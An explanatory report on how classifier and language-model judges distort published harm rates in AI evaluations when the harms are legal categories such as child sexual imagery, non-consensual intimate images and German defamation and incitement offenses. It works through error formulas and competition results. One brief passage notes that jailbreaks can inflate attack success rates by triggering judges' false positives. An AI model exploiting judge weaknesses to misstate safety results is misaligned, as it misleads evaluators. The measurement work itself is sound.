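# Using Imperfect Classifiers to Measure Legally Defined Harms in AI Evaluations

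## What does it mean to use a classifier as a judge of harm?

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which someone sends requests to an AI system, or collects outputs it has already produced, and scores the results. Safety evaluations often produce a harm rate, the share of outputs that fall into a harmful category, such as threats or sexual images of children. AI companies publish harm rates when they release a model, and newspapers and campaign groups also publish them when they think a product is already doing damage.

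An evaluation usually produces too many outputs for people to read them all, so another model labels them. A judge here is a classifier or language model that labels each output as inside or outside the harm category, and a flag is a label of "inside". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) defines automated evaluation as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union wrote the document for outside testers.

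The apparent rate is the share of outputs that the judge flags, and the true rate is the share that actually belongs to the category. The two differ unless the judge's mistakes cancel out. The difference matters a lot when the harm is a legal category, meaning a class of content or conduct defined by statute or case law. Anyone who reads that a certain percentage of a chatbot's images are illegal will think the evaluator counted offenses, when the evaluator only counted the images that the judge flagged.

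### From prompts to a published rate

An evaluator first decides which outputs to examine. One option is to write prompts and collect the answers, as in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, where the harmful requests span 16 policy areas and seven languages. Another is to start from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations that represent difficult examples from production data. OpenAI built that set around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A rate from hard prompts shows how a system responds when someone tries to get harmful output. An evaluator needs a random sample of ordinary outputs to estimate how often the harm occurs in ordinary use.

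Next, the system under test produces its answers, and its configuration affects the result. Anthropic tests the same model with and without the standing instructions it adds on its consumer website, and leaves out some other safeguards that run in the live product. The judge then labels each output, often with the original request beside it. The evaluator publishes the share of outputs that the judge flagged, or sometimes the share it did not flag, as a "harmless response rate".

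When a classifier's results are reported as a rate, the denominator matters as much as the count. For a test of honesty, Anthropic (2026) ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with a Claude model and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behavior. The company scored each behavior even in sessions where that behavior was unlikely to come up, so it recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

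Some publishers also turn the rate into a total. In early 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined images that the chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X. It labeled a random sample of 20,000 with the help of AI and applied the resulting shares to the full set, an estimated 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each percentage point of net error in the sample therefore moves the total by 46,000 images. The New York Times (2026) instead ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two models, one to find images containing women and another to identify sexual images. People then reviewed a selection.

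### Kinds of judge

String matching is the simplest automatic method, and it hardly counts as judging. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of nearly 20 ways of scoring harmfulness, describes how a program looks for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" to decide whether the system refused. An answer that refuses in unusual words, or rambles harmlessly, can therefore count as harmful.

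A trained classifier is a model that developers have fitted to labeled examples, often thousands, until it reproduces the labels. What it classifies as the harm depends on those examples, so if the definition of the harm changes, somebody has to label new ones.

A prompted language model receives a written definition of the harm and an output to judge, and returns a label or a score. Changing the definition takes only a few minutes of editing, which explains much of the method's popularity. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label content against whatever policy the user supplies, says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. In a strict test that required the right label under several policies at once, the larger model succeeded on 46.3 percent of items. A model may also fail to follow the definition it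 is given. Yang and colleagues found that prompted judges overrated the harmfulness of empty affirmations, answers that agree to help but provide nothing useful, even when the instructions told them to treat such answers as harmless.

The two kinds often work together. Because reasoning from a policy is slow and expensive, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its larger internal model assesses. The larger model is the better judge, but it never assesses harmful content that the smaller classifiers miss.

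A panel combines the votes of several judges. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large model with several smaller ones from different developers, and found that the panel did better at less than a seventh of the cost. *AILuminate*, an industry safety benchmark, also grades responses by combining several evaluators (*AILuminate*, 2025). Panels are used in the hope that different models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine leading models from seven families, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent voters, because they erred on the same items. The best single model did as well as the whole panel or better. Kohli's models were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so the figure of two may not hold for harm labels.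 Still, the result is a good reason to treat a unanimous panel as weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical test can illustrate the effect of a judge's mistakes. Of its 1,000 outputs, 50 truly belong to the harm category. The judge flags 100 outputs, 40 of them correctly.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
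| Truly in the category | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truly outside it | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true rate is 5 percent (50 out of 1,000), but the apparent rate is 10 percent (100 out of 1,000), so the published figure would be double the true rate.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 890 of 950, or about 93.7 percent. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true cases, here 40 of 100, or 40 percent. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated within the rows of the table, and precision within a column.

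Many papers also report F1, which folds precision and sensitivity into one number by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

F1 is convenient for ranking judges but poor for interpreting a reported harm rate. Suppose a different judge flags 50 of 1,000 outputs, 40 of them correctly, in a set with 100 true cases. Its precision is 80 percent and its sensitivity is 40 percent, so its F1 is again 0.53. But it reports a harm rate of 5 percent, half the true rate of 10 percent, while the earlier judge with the same F1 reported double the true rate.

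Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can mislead even more. In the table it is (40 + 890) / 1,000, or 93 percent, even though most of the judge's flags are wrong. Non-cases outnumber true cases by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging about 6 percent of the non-cases produces 60 false flags, more than there are true cases. A program that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy than the judge, at 95 percent.

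In *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges from nine providers, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) note that people usually validate a judge by its accuracy, meaning how often it exactly matches the reference label. This measure doesn't correct for matches that would happen by chance, and they conclude that it systematically overstates how well a judge can tell one kind of output from another.

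Precision depends on how common the harm is. On a test set in which half the outputs are true cases, the same judge's precision rises to about 93 percent, with no change in its sensitivity or specificity. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of how often flags are correct on real traffic, where the harm may be rare.

A judge's false positives can also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and researchers who study them usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced harmful output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples, warns that an attack may raise this rate by triggering the judge's false positives, without eliciting more harmful output.

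### Sampling error and the ordinary interval

There is a second source of error, and evaluators handle it far more often. The 1,000 outputs are a sample. Another 1,000 from the same system would contain a somewhat different number of flags. If the outputs are independent random draws, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for a share p in a sample of size n is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the apparent rate of 10 percent, the square root is about 0.0095 and the margin is about 1.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 8.1 to 11.9 percent. If the evaluator repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the quantity the method estimates.

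That quantity is the share of all the system's outputs that this judge would flag. The true share in the sample, 5 percent, lies well outside the interval. If people had labeled the same 1,000 outputs without error, the formula would have given an interval of 3.6 to 6.4 percent, which does not overlap the judge's interval. More data would only narrow the judge's interval around the wrong value. With 100,000 outputs and the same error rates, it would run from 9.8 to 10.2 percent.

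Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this to the standard methods for putting error bars on AI tests, which assume the judge's labels are true. In their extreme example, a judge answers yes to everything, so the measured rate is 100 percent whatever the true rate is. For a rate of 100 percent, the formula above gives a margin of zero.

The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. Anthropic's test of help with covert influence campaigns, for instance, uses 16 scenarios and generates ten conversations from each. If conversations from the same scenario tend to be similar, the 160 conversations provide less information than 160 unrelated ones would, and the formula gives too narrow a range.

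A "±" after a harm rate covers at most part of the uncertainty. Anthropic prints such margins beside its rates, and OpenAI gives 95 percent intervals for some of its jailbreak tests. Measuring the judge's own errors requires comparing its labels with human ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends doing this on a representative sample, as well as reporting statistical uncertainty. But its guidance mostly concerns tests of model capabilities, and it expressly excludes adversarial safety testing and tests of how models tend to behave, which produce most harm rates. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was seeking comments in early 2026 on a draft guide to automated testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

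### Which definition of harm?

The rows of the table depend on a prior decision about what belongs in the category. A judge may be applying an everyday notion of harm, a company's policy or a legal definition, and the same output can count as harmful under one and not under another.

An evaluator who asks a language model whether a post is hate speech gets an answer based on the everyday meaning of the term. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) collects definitions from many sources, including chatbots. Google's Gemini describes hate speech as language that attacks people over things they cannot control, and lists disability and sexual orientation among its examples. The code of conduct agreed between the European Commission and technology companies is narrower, covering public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion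 or ethnic origin. A private message mocking somebody's disability fits Gemini's description but falls outside the code, because the message is not public and the code does not list disability.

AI developers mostly grade against company policies. These policies are meant to prevent harm, and a developer may intentionally make them, or the grading based on them, broad. Anthropic calls the grading of its harmful-request test "deliberately conservative". In one case, the model refused to name a drug dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. The evaluation flagged many answers like this for their procedural detail, including some that discouraged drug use. The grading did not address whether any statute forbids such answers.

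A few researchers have asked classifiers to apply the law itself. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition on German-language text, gave a language model information about sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code and had it decide whether social media posts amounted to defamatory offenses. Including concrete legal knowledge in the prompt helped, but choosing what to include takes some legal work. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out that legal systems rarely have one definition of hate speech and instead regulate partly overlapping categories, such as incitement to hatred, group defamation and threats, whose boundaries vary with national constitutional tradition. A rate of "illegal hate speech" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the offense and the country.

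In the example of 1,000 outputs, the 50 true cases might be those that meet every element of a statute, while the judge was applying a broader company policy. All 60 of the "false" flags could then be correct under that policy. If so, the judge's precision on the same 100 flags would be 100 percent for the policy and 40 percent for the law. A company can therefore validate its judge against its own rules and still not know how often the judge is wrong about the offense.

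## Can a classifier measure a category that the law defines?

To measure how often a classifier is wrong about an offense, an evaluator has to check each element of the offense against the output. Some elements are visible in an image or a post. Others concern the person depicted, the publisher's state of mind or the effects of publication, and even a perfect classifier could not determine them from the output. The table sorts the main elements of four offenses by what the output alone can establish.

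| Legal category | Element | What the output does |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of minors (US) | Sexually explicit conduct | Usually shows it |
| | A real participant is under 18 | Suggests it |
| | A viewer would take a synthetic figure for a real minor | Shows it |
| | A real child's likeness appears | Suggests it |
| Intimate images of adults (US) | Nudity or sexual conduct | Shows it |
| | The person is identifiable | Suggests it |
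| | The person did not consent | Cannot show it |
| | The publisher intended or caused harm | Cannot show it |
| Insult and defamation (Germany) | Contempt for a person or specific group | Usually shows it |
| | A factual claim is false | Cannot show it |
| | The speaker knew it was false | Cannot show it |
| Incitement to hatred (Germany) | The target is a protected group | Usually shows it |
| | The post incites hatred or calls for violence | Suggests it |
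| | The post could disturb the public peace | Suggests it |

Context can supply some of the missing information. If a user asked a chatbot to undress a named classmate, the request is strong evidence about identity and consent, so a classifier given both the prompt and the picture can do better than one given only the picture.

### Sexual images of minors

US federal law defines this category in the U.S. Code's *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter*, which still uses the term "child pornography". A minor is anyone under 18. The image must depict sexually explicit conduct and meet one of three conditions: its production involved a real minor; it is a digital image that is, or is "indistinguishable" from, one of a real minor; or someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part.

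The law treats age differently in each case. If a real person took part, the test is that person's actual age, so a 17-year-old who looks 25 still counts as a minor. A wholly synthetic figure has no actual age, so the test is whether an ordinary viewer would conclude that the image depicts an actual minor. For an altered image, the relevant age is that of the real person whose likeness it uses, though prosecutors do not have to prove who that person is. A classifier that estimates apparent age therefore bears directly on the legal test for synthetic images. In the other two cases, its estimate is only evidence of actual age, and that evidence is weakest for people close to 18.

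The definition of "indistinguishable" excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A classifier that flags a sexual cartoon of a child is wrong about that part of section 2256, but it may be right about a separate offense. The statute in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1466A* covers obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and obscenity depends partly on community standards. An earlier version of section 2256 covered any image that "appears to be" of a minor, but the Supreme Court struck down that language in 2002, and Congress replaced it with the narrower "indistinguishable" test the following year.

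In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "indecent" photographs and pseudo-photographs of people under 18. A pseudo-photograph is an image, typically made on a computer, that appears to be a photograph. If the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, the Act treats them as a child even if some of their physical features are adult. Apparent age therefore decides whether a realistic synthetic image counts as showing a child, much as in the United States. But "indecent" is broader than the American list of sexual conduct, and juries judge it by ordinary standards of propriety. Cartoons fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which sets stricter conditions. Because the American and English definitions differ, an evaluator who wants a rate for each jurisdiction needs two sets of labels.

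### Intimate images made without consent

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images online. An AI-made image of an adult, which the Act calls a digital forgery, is covered only if the person is identifiable and a reasonable viewer would find the image indistinguishable from an authentic one. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant knowingly published it without the person's consent, and that publication caused harm or was intended to. The offense excludes images showing what the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and images that are a matter of public concern.

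A classifier can detect nudity well enough, but it can't detect consent from an image, and the same image can be lawful or criminal depending on whether its subject agreed to publication. Identity is also hard to establish, because a synthetic face may belong to nobody or to somebody the labeler has never seen. And if an evaluator only prompts a model and stores the outputs, nobody has published them, so none of them completes the offense. The evaluator can only measure how many outputs would meet the elements of the offense that are visible in the image if somebody published them.

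The Act's removal rules address the consent problem by relying on the victim's report. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, which includes a good-faith statement that the depicted person did not consent. A judge working from images alone does not have this statement.

### Insult, defamation and incitement in Germany

Sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code protect personal honor. Section 185 punishes insults, typically expressions of contempt that nobody can prove true or false. Section 186 covers disparaging factual claims, made to third parties, whose truth cannot be established. Section 187 covers claims that the speaker knows are false.

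In 2019, Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch turned these sections into six yes-or-no decisions that a person can make from a post's text. According to *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, the labeler first decides whether the post targets a living individual or specific group, then whether it is disparaging, and then whether it is a factual claim or an opinion. If it is an opinion, the labeler weighs honor against free speech through three more decisions: whether the post is purely an abusive insult, whether it contributes to a debate of public interest, and whether it goes beyond plausible criticism mainly to offend. If it is a factual claim, the labeler stops there, because a court would need evidence about whether the claim is true.

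For that entry, the Munich team had to label every post as punishable or not, so it labeled undecided cases as not punishable. A post that falsely accuses a named neighbor of theft is therefore labeled not punishable, even though it is an obvious candidate for section 187. The resulting rate covers insults much better than defamation.

Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, divides the first variant of incitement to hatred, section 130(1), into three required parts: an attack, a protected target and suitability to disturb the public peace. The attack can be either incitement to hatred or a call for violent or arbitrary measures. One post in his data calls for ethnic Germans to be wiped out, which is a call for violence against a national group. He concludes that it is not punishable because a majority population faces no realistic threat of exclusion, though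 he describes the case as contested. A classifier that checks only for violent language and an ethnic target would flag the post whether or not it is punishable.

### Which country, and what standard of proof?

The same output can be lawful in one country and criminal in another. Holocaust denial is an offense under section 130(3) of the German Criminal Code, while the US Constitution generally protects it. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) notes more broadly that EU legislation penalizes speech against groups, while US law is largely restricted to speech against individuals. Legal definitions of intimate images also differ. If somebody edits a photograph so that a clothed woman appears in her underwear, and shares it without her consent, English law can treat it as an intimate image. The same picture would normally fall outside the US Take It Down Act, which requires uncovered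 body parts or sexual conduct.

The *German Criminal Code*, in Gesetze im Internet's English translation, also extends German law to some incitement committed abroad if the content reaches the public in Germany. Whether the law applies depends partly on the author's nationality or residence, and neither is visible in the text of a post.

Even within one country, the answer depends on who decides. A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution has proved every element beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can have severe consequences. *Strafrechtsverschärfung* (Rath, 2026) describes German plans to bar anyone sentenced to at least a year in prison for incitement from running for office or joining the civil service.

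The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 sets a lower standard for platforms deciding whether content is illegal. A platform needs "reasonable grounds to infer" that all elements of an offense are present, including the mental elements, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defense would succeed. It judges this from the information reasonably available to it. If a bot generated the content, the relevant state of mind is that of the person assumed to control the bot.

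Suppose a platform can reasonably infer that 60 of 100 posts are illegal, but prosecutors could prove the offense for only 15. Both counts can be correct, but a report that 60 percent of the posts were "illegal" would mislead readers who assume that courts would convict in all those cases. The Act does not attach a probability to reasonable grounds, so a judge's confidence score does not settle whether the standard is met. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) prompted models to choose among four grades, from "not prosecutable" to "surely prosecutable". These grades are more informative than a yes or no, but neither the platform standard nor the criminal standard corresponds to a particular grade.

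### Giving models the law

The GermEval 2026 competition devoted one task to sections 185 to 187. The organizers supplied 3,263 labeled tweets from a right-wing extremist network, of which 415, or 12.7 percent, were positive. They withheld the labels of another 577 for the final test.

The Munich team compared four ways of giving a model the law. The shortest prompt contained only the section numbers and titles. A second added a description of the offense, and a third laid out the six decisions. In the fourth approach, the model made each decision separately and a program derived the final label.

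The main score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative posts. Across four open models, it rose from 0.534 with titles to 0.592 with separate decisions. The description (0.567) did slightly better than the six decisions in a single prompt (0.559), so more legal detail did not always help. Adding eight labeled examples raised the average score from 0.495 to 0.574. The choice of model affected the score far more than the legal detail or the examples did. A simple program that copied the label of the most similar training tweet scored 0.644, and only one of the four models consistently beat it.

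OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did badly when it had only the titles. It flagged every positive tweet, but fewer than one in five of its flags were correct. Its macro-F1 was 0.440, lower than the 0.466 scored by a program that never flags anything. The next table shows the apparent harm rates that some of these judges would produce. The apparent rate is the labeled rate, 12.7 percent, multiplied by sensitivity and divided by precision.

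| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Apparent rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, titles only | 19.2% | 100% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, separate decisions and examples | 41.5% | 74.7% | 23% |
| Gemma-4 26B, six decisions in one prompt and examples | 44.5% | 74.0% | 21% |
| Gemma-4 E4B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 43.1% | 8% |

The two Gemma models have nearly the same macro-F1, 0.733 and 0.741, but one would give a rate almost three times as high as the other. Some tweets also lack the information needed to classify them. When Gemma-4 26B had to make the six decisions separately without examples, it returned a request for more information on 648 tweets, about a fifth of the total. Many contained pronouns such as "they" without indicating whom they meant, so the text did not settle whether the post had a valid target. With examples in the prompt, the model was much more likely to answer, even though the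 tweets were just as ambiguous.

The winning system, described in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026), combined nine fine-tuned models by majority vote. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.830 on the withheld tweets, against 0.74 for the Munich team's best entry. Fine-tuning beat prompting for every model tested, so the models apparently learned the boundary better from a few thousand labeled examples than from a written explanation. But the examples all came from one network, and Steigerwald and colleagues warn that the system must be validated again before anyone uses it on another platform or under other laws.

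Findings on incitement are less consistent. Much of the research uses a dataset from *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022). The paper found that laypeople could label consistently once the legal assessment was split into a series of simpler decisions. Two paid lay annotators labeled 1,000 posts on 15 elements, and a legal expert reviewed about a tenth.

*Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) used posts from this dataset to test how much law a model needs. The most abstract prompts gave the title of the offense, others gave its full or simplified text, and the most concrete asked separate questions about its elements. Models did better with the more abstract prompts, the opposite of the Munich team's average result. All the models did much worse than legal experts and barely matched laypeople following the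 scheme. Models often contradicted themselves when given only abstract knowledge. With concrete rules, they identified target groups reasonably well but struggled to decide whether the conduct amounted to incitement.

Zufall and colleagues found the same weakness in an older experiment, in which they trained separate models for separate elements of the offense. The models for recognizing a group or incitement to violence had F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.83, but the model for incitement to hatred scored no higher than 0.11. Their classifier for the whole offense caught 28 percent of punishable posts. Combining the separate models raised that to 43 percent, but precision fell from 69 to 41 percent.

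Von Cossel got much better results by having a fixed logical tree, rather than the language model, make the final decision. The model used short legal notes to answer a yes-or-no question about each element, and the tree combined the answers. For comparison, he gave models either the statute, the definitions and the same logic as ordinary instructions, or almost no guidance. On 868 posts where the lay annotators agreed, GPT-4o with the full instructions caught 99 percent of the positives, but only 34 percent of its flags were correct. With the tree, it caught 84 percent of the positives, and 83 percent of its flags were correct.

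With the tree, three of the six models performed well on both measures. GPT-5 mini caught only 14 percent of positives, because a single wrong "no" on a required element makes the whole classification negative. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method, and his expert-labeled test contained only nine positive posts. On that test, GPT-4o's precision with the tree was 62 percent, about twice its precision with full instructions, but classifying a couple of posts differently would change that figure noticeably.

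The evidence is mixed on whether breaking an offense into elements works as long as a program combines the answers. The Munich team's best open model did better when it handled all six decisions itself, and the studies differ in their models, offenses and data.

### Wrong application or wrong definition

A judge can wrongly flag a post because it misapplies the right definition, for instance by overlooking that an insult targets no identifiable person, or because it correctly applies a different definition. Von Cossel's data contain likely cases of the second error. Most prompted models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes for merely mentioning it, even though the task covered only section 130(1) and denial falls under another subsection.

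He calls this "scope drift" and attributes it to training data in which offensive content is far more common than illegal content. In one German dataset he cites, toxicity labels outnumber illegality labels by about nine to one, so a perfect toxicity detector would flag about nine times as many posts as are illegal. His explanation is plausible, but his experiment does not test it. Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) likewise argued in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* that existing detectors did not follow enforceable definitions, and had legal experts label posts against eleven such definitions.

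The distinction matters because statistical correction can fix only the errors that show up in the audit sample, a set of outputs labeled by both people and the judge. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts break a platform's hate speech policy, and 50 of those also meet every element of a statute. The judge flags 180 of the 200 and 40 of the other 800, so the apparent rate is 22 percent.

The platform's staff label the audit sample using the policy. They find that the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. A standard correction uses these two figures:

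corrected rate = (apparent rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate) = (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20.

The corrected rate of 20 percent is exactly right under the policy's definition, but it is four times the legal rate of 5 percent. Labeling more posts under the policy would only make the platform more confident in the 20 percent figure.

Suppose lawyers label the sample using the statute and find that the judge flagged 48 of the 50 illegal posts and 172 of the other 950, for a sensitivity of 96 percent and a false positive rate of about 18.1 percent. The same formula then gives an estimate of 5 percent. To find out which fault a judge has, an evaluator can label one sample under both the policy and the statute. If the judge's labels match the policy labels closely and the legal labels poorly, it is probably applying the policy.

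An intimate image alone doesn't give even a lawyer, let alone a classifier, enough information to determine whether the person shown consented. Unless the sample comes with outside evidence about consent, expert labels for that element are guesses too. Experts also disagree about evidence they can see.

### What proxies are good for

Proxy labels are still useful because an evaluator can run the same judge, with the same definition, on every version of a system with little effort. Legal labels take more work. Von Cossel's tree for one offense needed seven or eight hours of expert time before anyone used it, and a lawyer reviewing posts one by one would need far more for a large evaluation.

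A proxy with a fixed definition would also keep figures comparable when the law changes. In August 2026, the Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026) reported a bill from Germany's upper house that would make denying Israel's right to exist a new form of incitement. If it passed, the rate of illegal posts could rise immediately without any change in what people or chatbots write.

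A proxy tracks illegal content only if the illegal share of what it measures stays roughly constant. Suppose a platform has 200 policy violations, 50 of which are illegal posts. If a filter removes half of the illegal posts and half of the other violations, the policy violation rate and the illegal content rate both halve. But a filter that removes 100 of the milder, legal violations also halves the policy violation rate, while leaving all 50 illegal posts in place.

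Proxies can also select material for people to review. The Munich team and von Cossel recommend this use, but it works only if the proxy misses little of the relevant material. Even the best configurations of the Munich team's four open models missed 26 to 57 percent of the criminally relevant posts, which would never have reached a reviewer.

Finally, a proxy can set an upper limit on the share of images that meet a legal definition. The Take It Down Act's definition of a digital forgery of an adult requires nudity or sexual conduct. If careful labeling finds that 3 percent of a system's images show an adult naked or in sexual conduct, then no more than 3 percent can meet that definition, whatever the facts about consent. That figure would not be an upper limit for the English offense, which can include images of people in their underwear.

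## How far can a judge's errors move a reported harm rate?

A judge's flags include the true cases it catches and the non-cases it flags by mistake. As a share of all outputs, the first group equals the sensitivity times the true rate. The second equals the false positive rate, which is one minus the specificity, times the share of non-cases. Adding them gives the apparent rate:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

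In symbols, with a for the apparent rate, t for the true rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

a = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

In the first example of 1,000 outputs, the true harm rate was 5 percent, and the judge had a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of about 6.3 percent. The formula gives a reported rate of 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.063 × 0.95, or about 10 percent, which matches the count in the table.

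Collecting the terms in t shows that the relation is a straight line:

a = (1 − Sp) + J × t, where J = Se + Sp − 1

J is Youden's J, which is zero for a judge that does no better than chance. If a system produces no harm at all, t is zero and the judge still reports its own false positive rate. For any judge better than chance, that is a floor under the apparent rate, apart from sampling noise. J is the slope, so it determines how much of a change in the true rate reaches the published figure. (The correction applied earlier to a platform's posts is this equation solved for t.)

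### The crossover point

The apparent rate is too high when false flags outnumber misses, and too low when misses outnumber false flags:

a − t = (1 − Sp) × (1 − t) − (1 − Se) × t

Setting the difference to zero gives the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

crossover = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

The judge overstates the harm rate below this crossover point and understates it above. For the judge with 80 percent sensitivity, the crossover is about 24 percent, so the judge overstates a true rate of 5 percent. Lee and colleagues derive the same threshold and use a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, which gives a crossover of 75 percent. Many individual labels are still wrong at the crossover, even though the total is correct.

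The same harm rate can be above one judge's crossover and below another's. In the German competition on defamatory tweets, the fine-tuned Gemma model would have understated the labeled rate of 12.7 percent, because its crossover was about 4.5 percent. GPT-5.5 with section titles missed none of the labeled cases, so its errors could only raise the rate.

### A test on 10,000 images

Error rates from a judge that has been carefully tested on an element of a legal category can show how these formulas work in practice. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic detectors of people under 18. Its Image-Caption Children in the Wild Dataset consists of captioned web images from a larger Google collection. Only 5.3 percent of the captions in that collection contained words such as "baby" or "girl", so a plain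 random sample would have contained few children. The researchers therefore used an object detector to discard images without people, then drew 10,000 at random from the remaining 951,217.

Annotators labeled an image "Child" if they thought it more likely than not that at least one person in it was under 18, and "NoChild" otherwise. They had to go by apparent age and could not look up who the person was. Drawings, sculptures and cartoon characters counted as people. An image could still be labeled "Child" if its quality was poor or a body was only partly visible.

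These rules only partly match section 2256, because they include drawings and use apparent age even for real people. The labels also cover only the age element, since the dataset was not about sexual content.

Two of the authors labeled the first 1,000 images separately, discussed their disagreements, and then did the same for the rest. Some disagreements were oversights, such as one of them missing a child in the background. Others were differences of opinion about age, and 63 images remained unresolved. Kireev and colleagues left those out of the tests, which used 1,675 images with a child and 8,262 without. They report a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of about 0.98. That figure is consistent with the 63 disagreements left after discussion, so it probably overstates how well two people would agree when labeling independently.

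The main detector was Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that estimates an age range for each face it finds. The researchers used two rules to turn these ranges into labels. The min-range rule flagged an image if the lower end of any face's range was below 18, and the mid-range rule flagged it if any range's midpoint was below 18. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, classified the captions alone. Two combined detectors flagged an image if either the caption or the face estimate suggested a child.

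With the min-range rule, Amazon's service correctly flagged 64.1 percent of the images with children and wrongly flagged 5.1 percent of those without. It found no face in 15.5 percent of the images with children, often because the face was hidden, very small or drawn, so no age cut-off could raise sensitivity above 84.5 percent. A cut-off high enough to reach that maximum also flagged 72.1 percent of the images without children.

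### What the error rates do to a harm rate

Suppose an evaluator uses this estimator to measure the share of a system's sexual images that appear to show minors, and that its error rates stay the same on those images. (They may not, and they may also differ between groups of people.) If the true rate is 0.5 percent, then 50 of 10,000 images belong to the category. The estimator flags about 32 of them, along with about 507 of the other 9,950:

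0.641 × 0.005 + 0.051 × 0.995 ≈ 0.054

The apparent rate is 5.4 percent, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.5 percent, and only about 6 percent of the flags are correct. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.25 percent, the apparent rate falls only to 5.2 percent. Someone reading the published figures would probably conclude that the fix had failed.

If the true rate is 20 percent, the judge flags 1,282 of 2,000 true cases and 408 of the 8,000 others. The apparent rate is 16.9 percent, so the same judge now understates the harm rate. It switches from overstating to understating at a true rate of 0.051 / (0.051 + 0.359), or about 12.4 percent, where false positives and missed cases are equal in number.

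Children appear in 16.9 percent of the labeled images in Kireev and colleagues' test set, not far above that crossover. The estimator would have reported about 15 percent. An evaluator who compared these two overall rates would have found the estimator nearly right, and could then have used it on a system where it is wrong by a factor of ten.

These detectors date from 2024 and 2025. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 methods, including on the same 10,000 images. The best method that used only the image was LLaVA-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures. The best method overall also gave LLaVA the caption and searched the caption for a long list of words that refer to children. The table's first five rows use error rates from Kireev and colleagues, and its last two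 use those from Creţu and colleagues. The three columns on the right are calculated from the formulas.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Apparent rate if true rate is 0.5% | Apparent rate if true rate is 20% | Crossover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3, caption only | 45.9% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 5.7% |
| Amazon, min-range | 64.1% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 16.9% | 12.4% |
| Amazon, mid-range | 61.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 14.2% | 6.0% |
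| DeepSeek-V3 or Amazon min-range | 75.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
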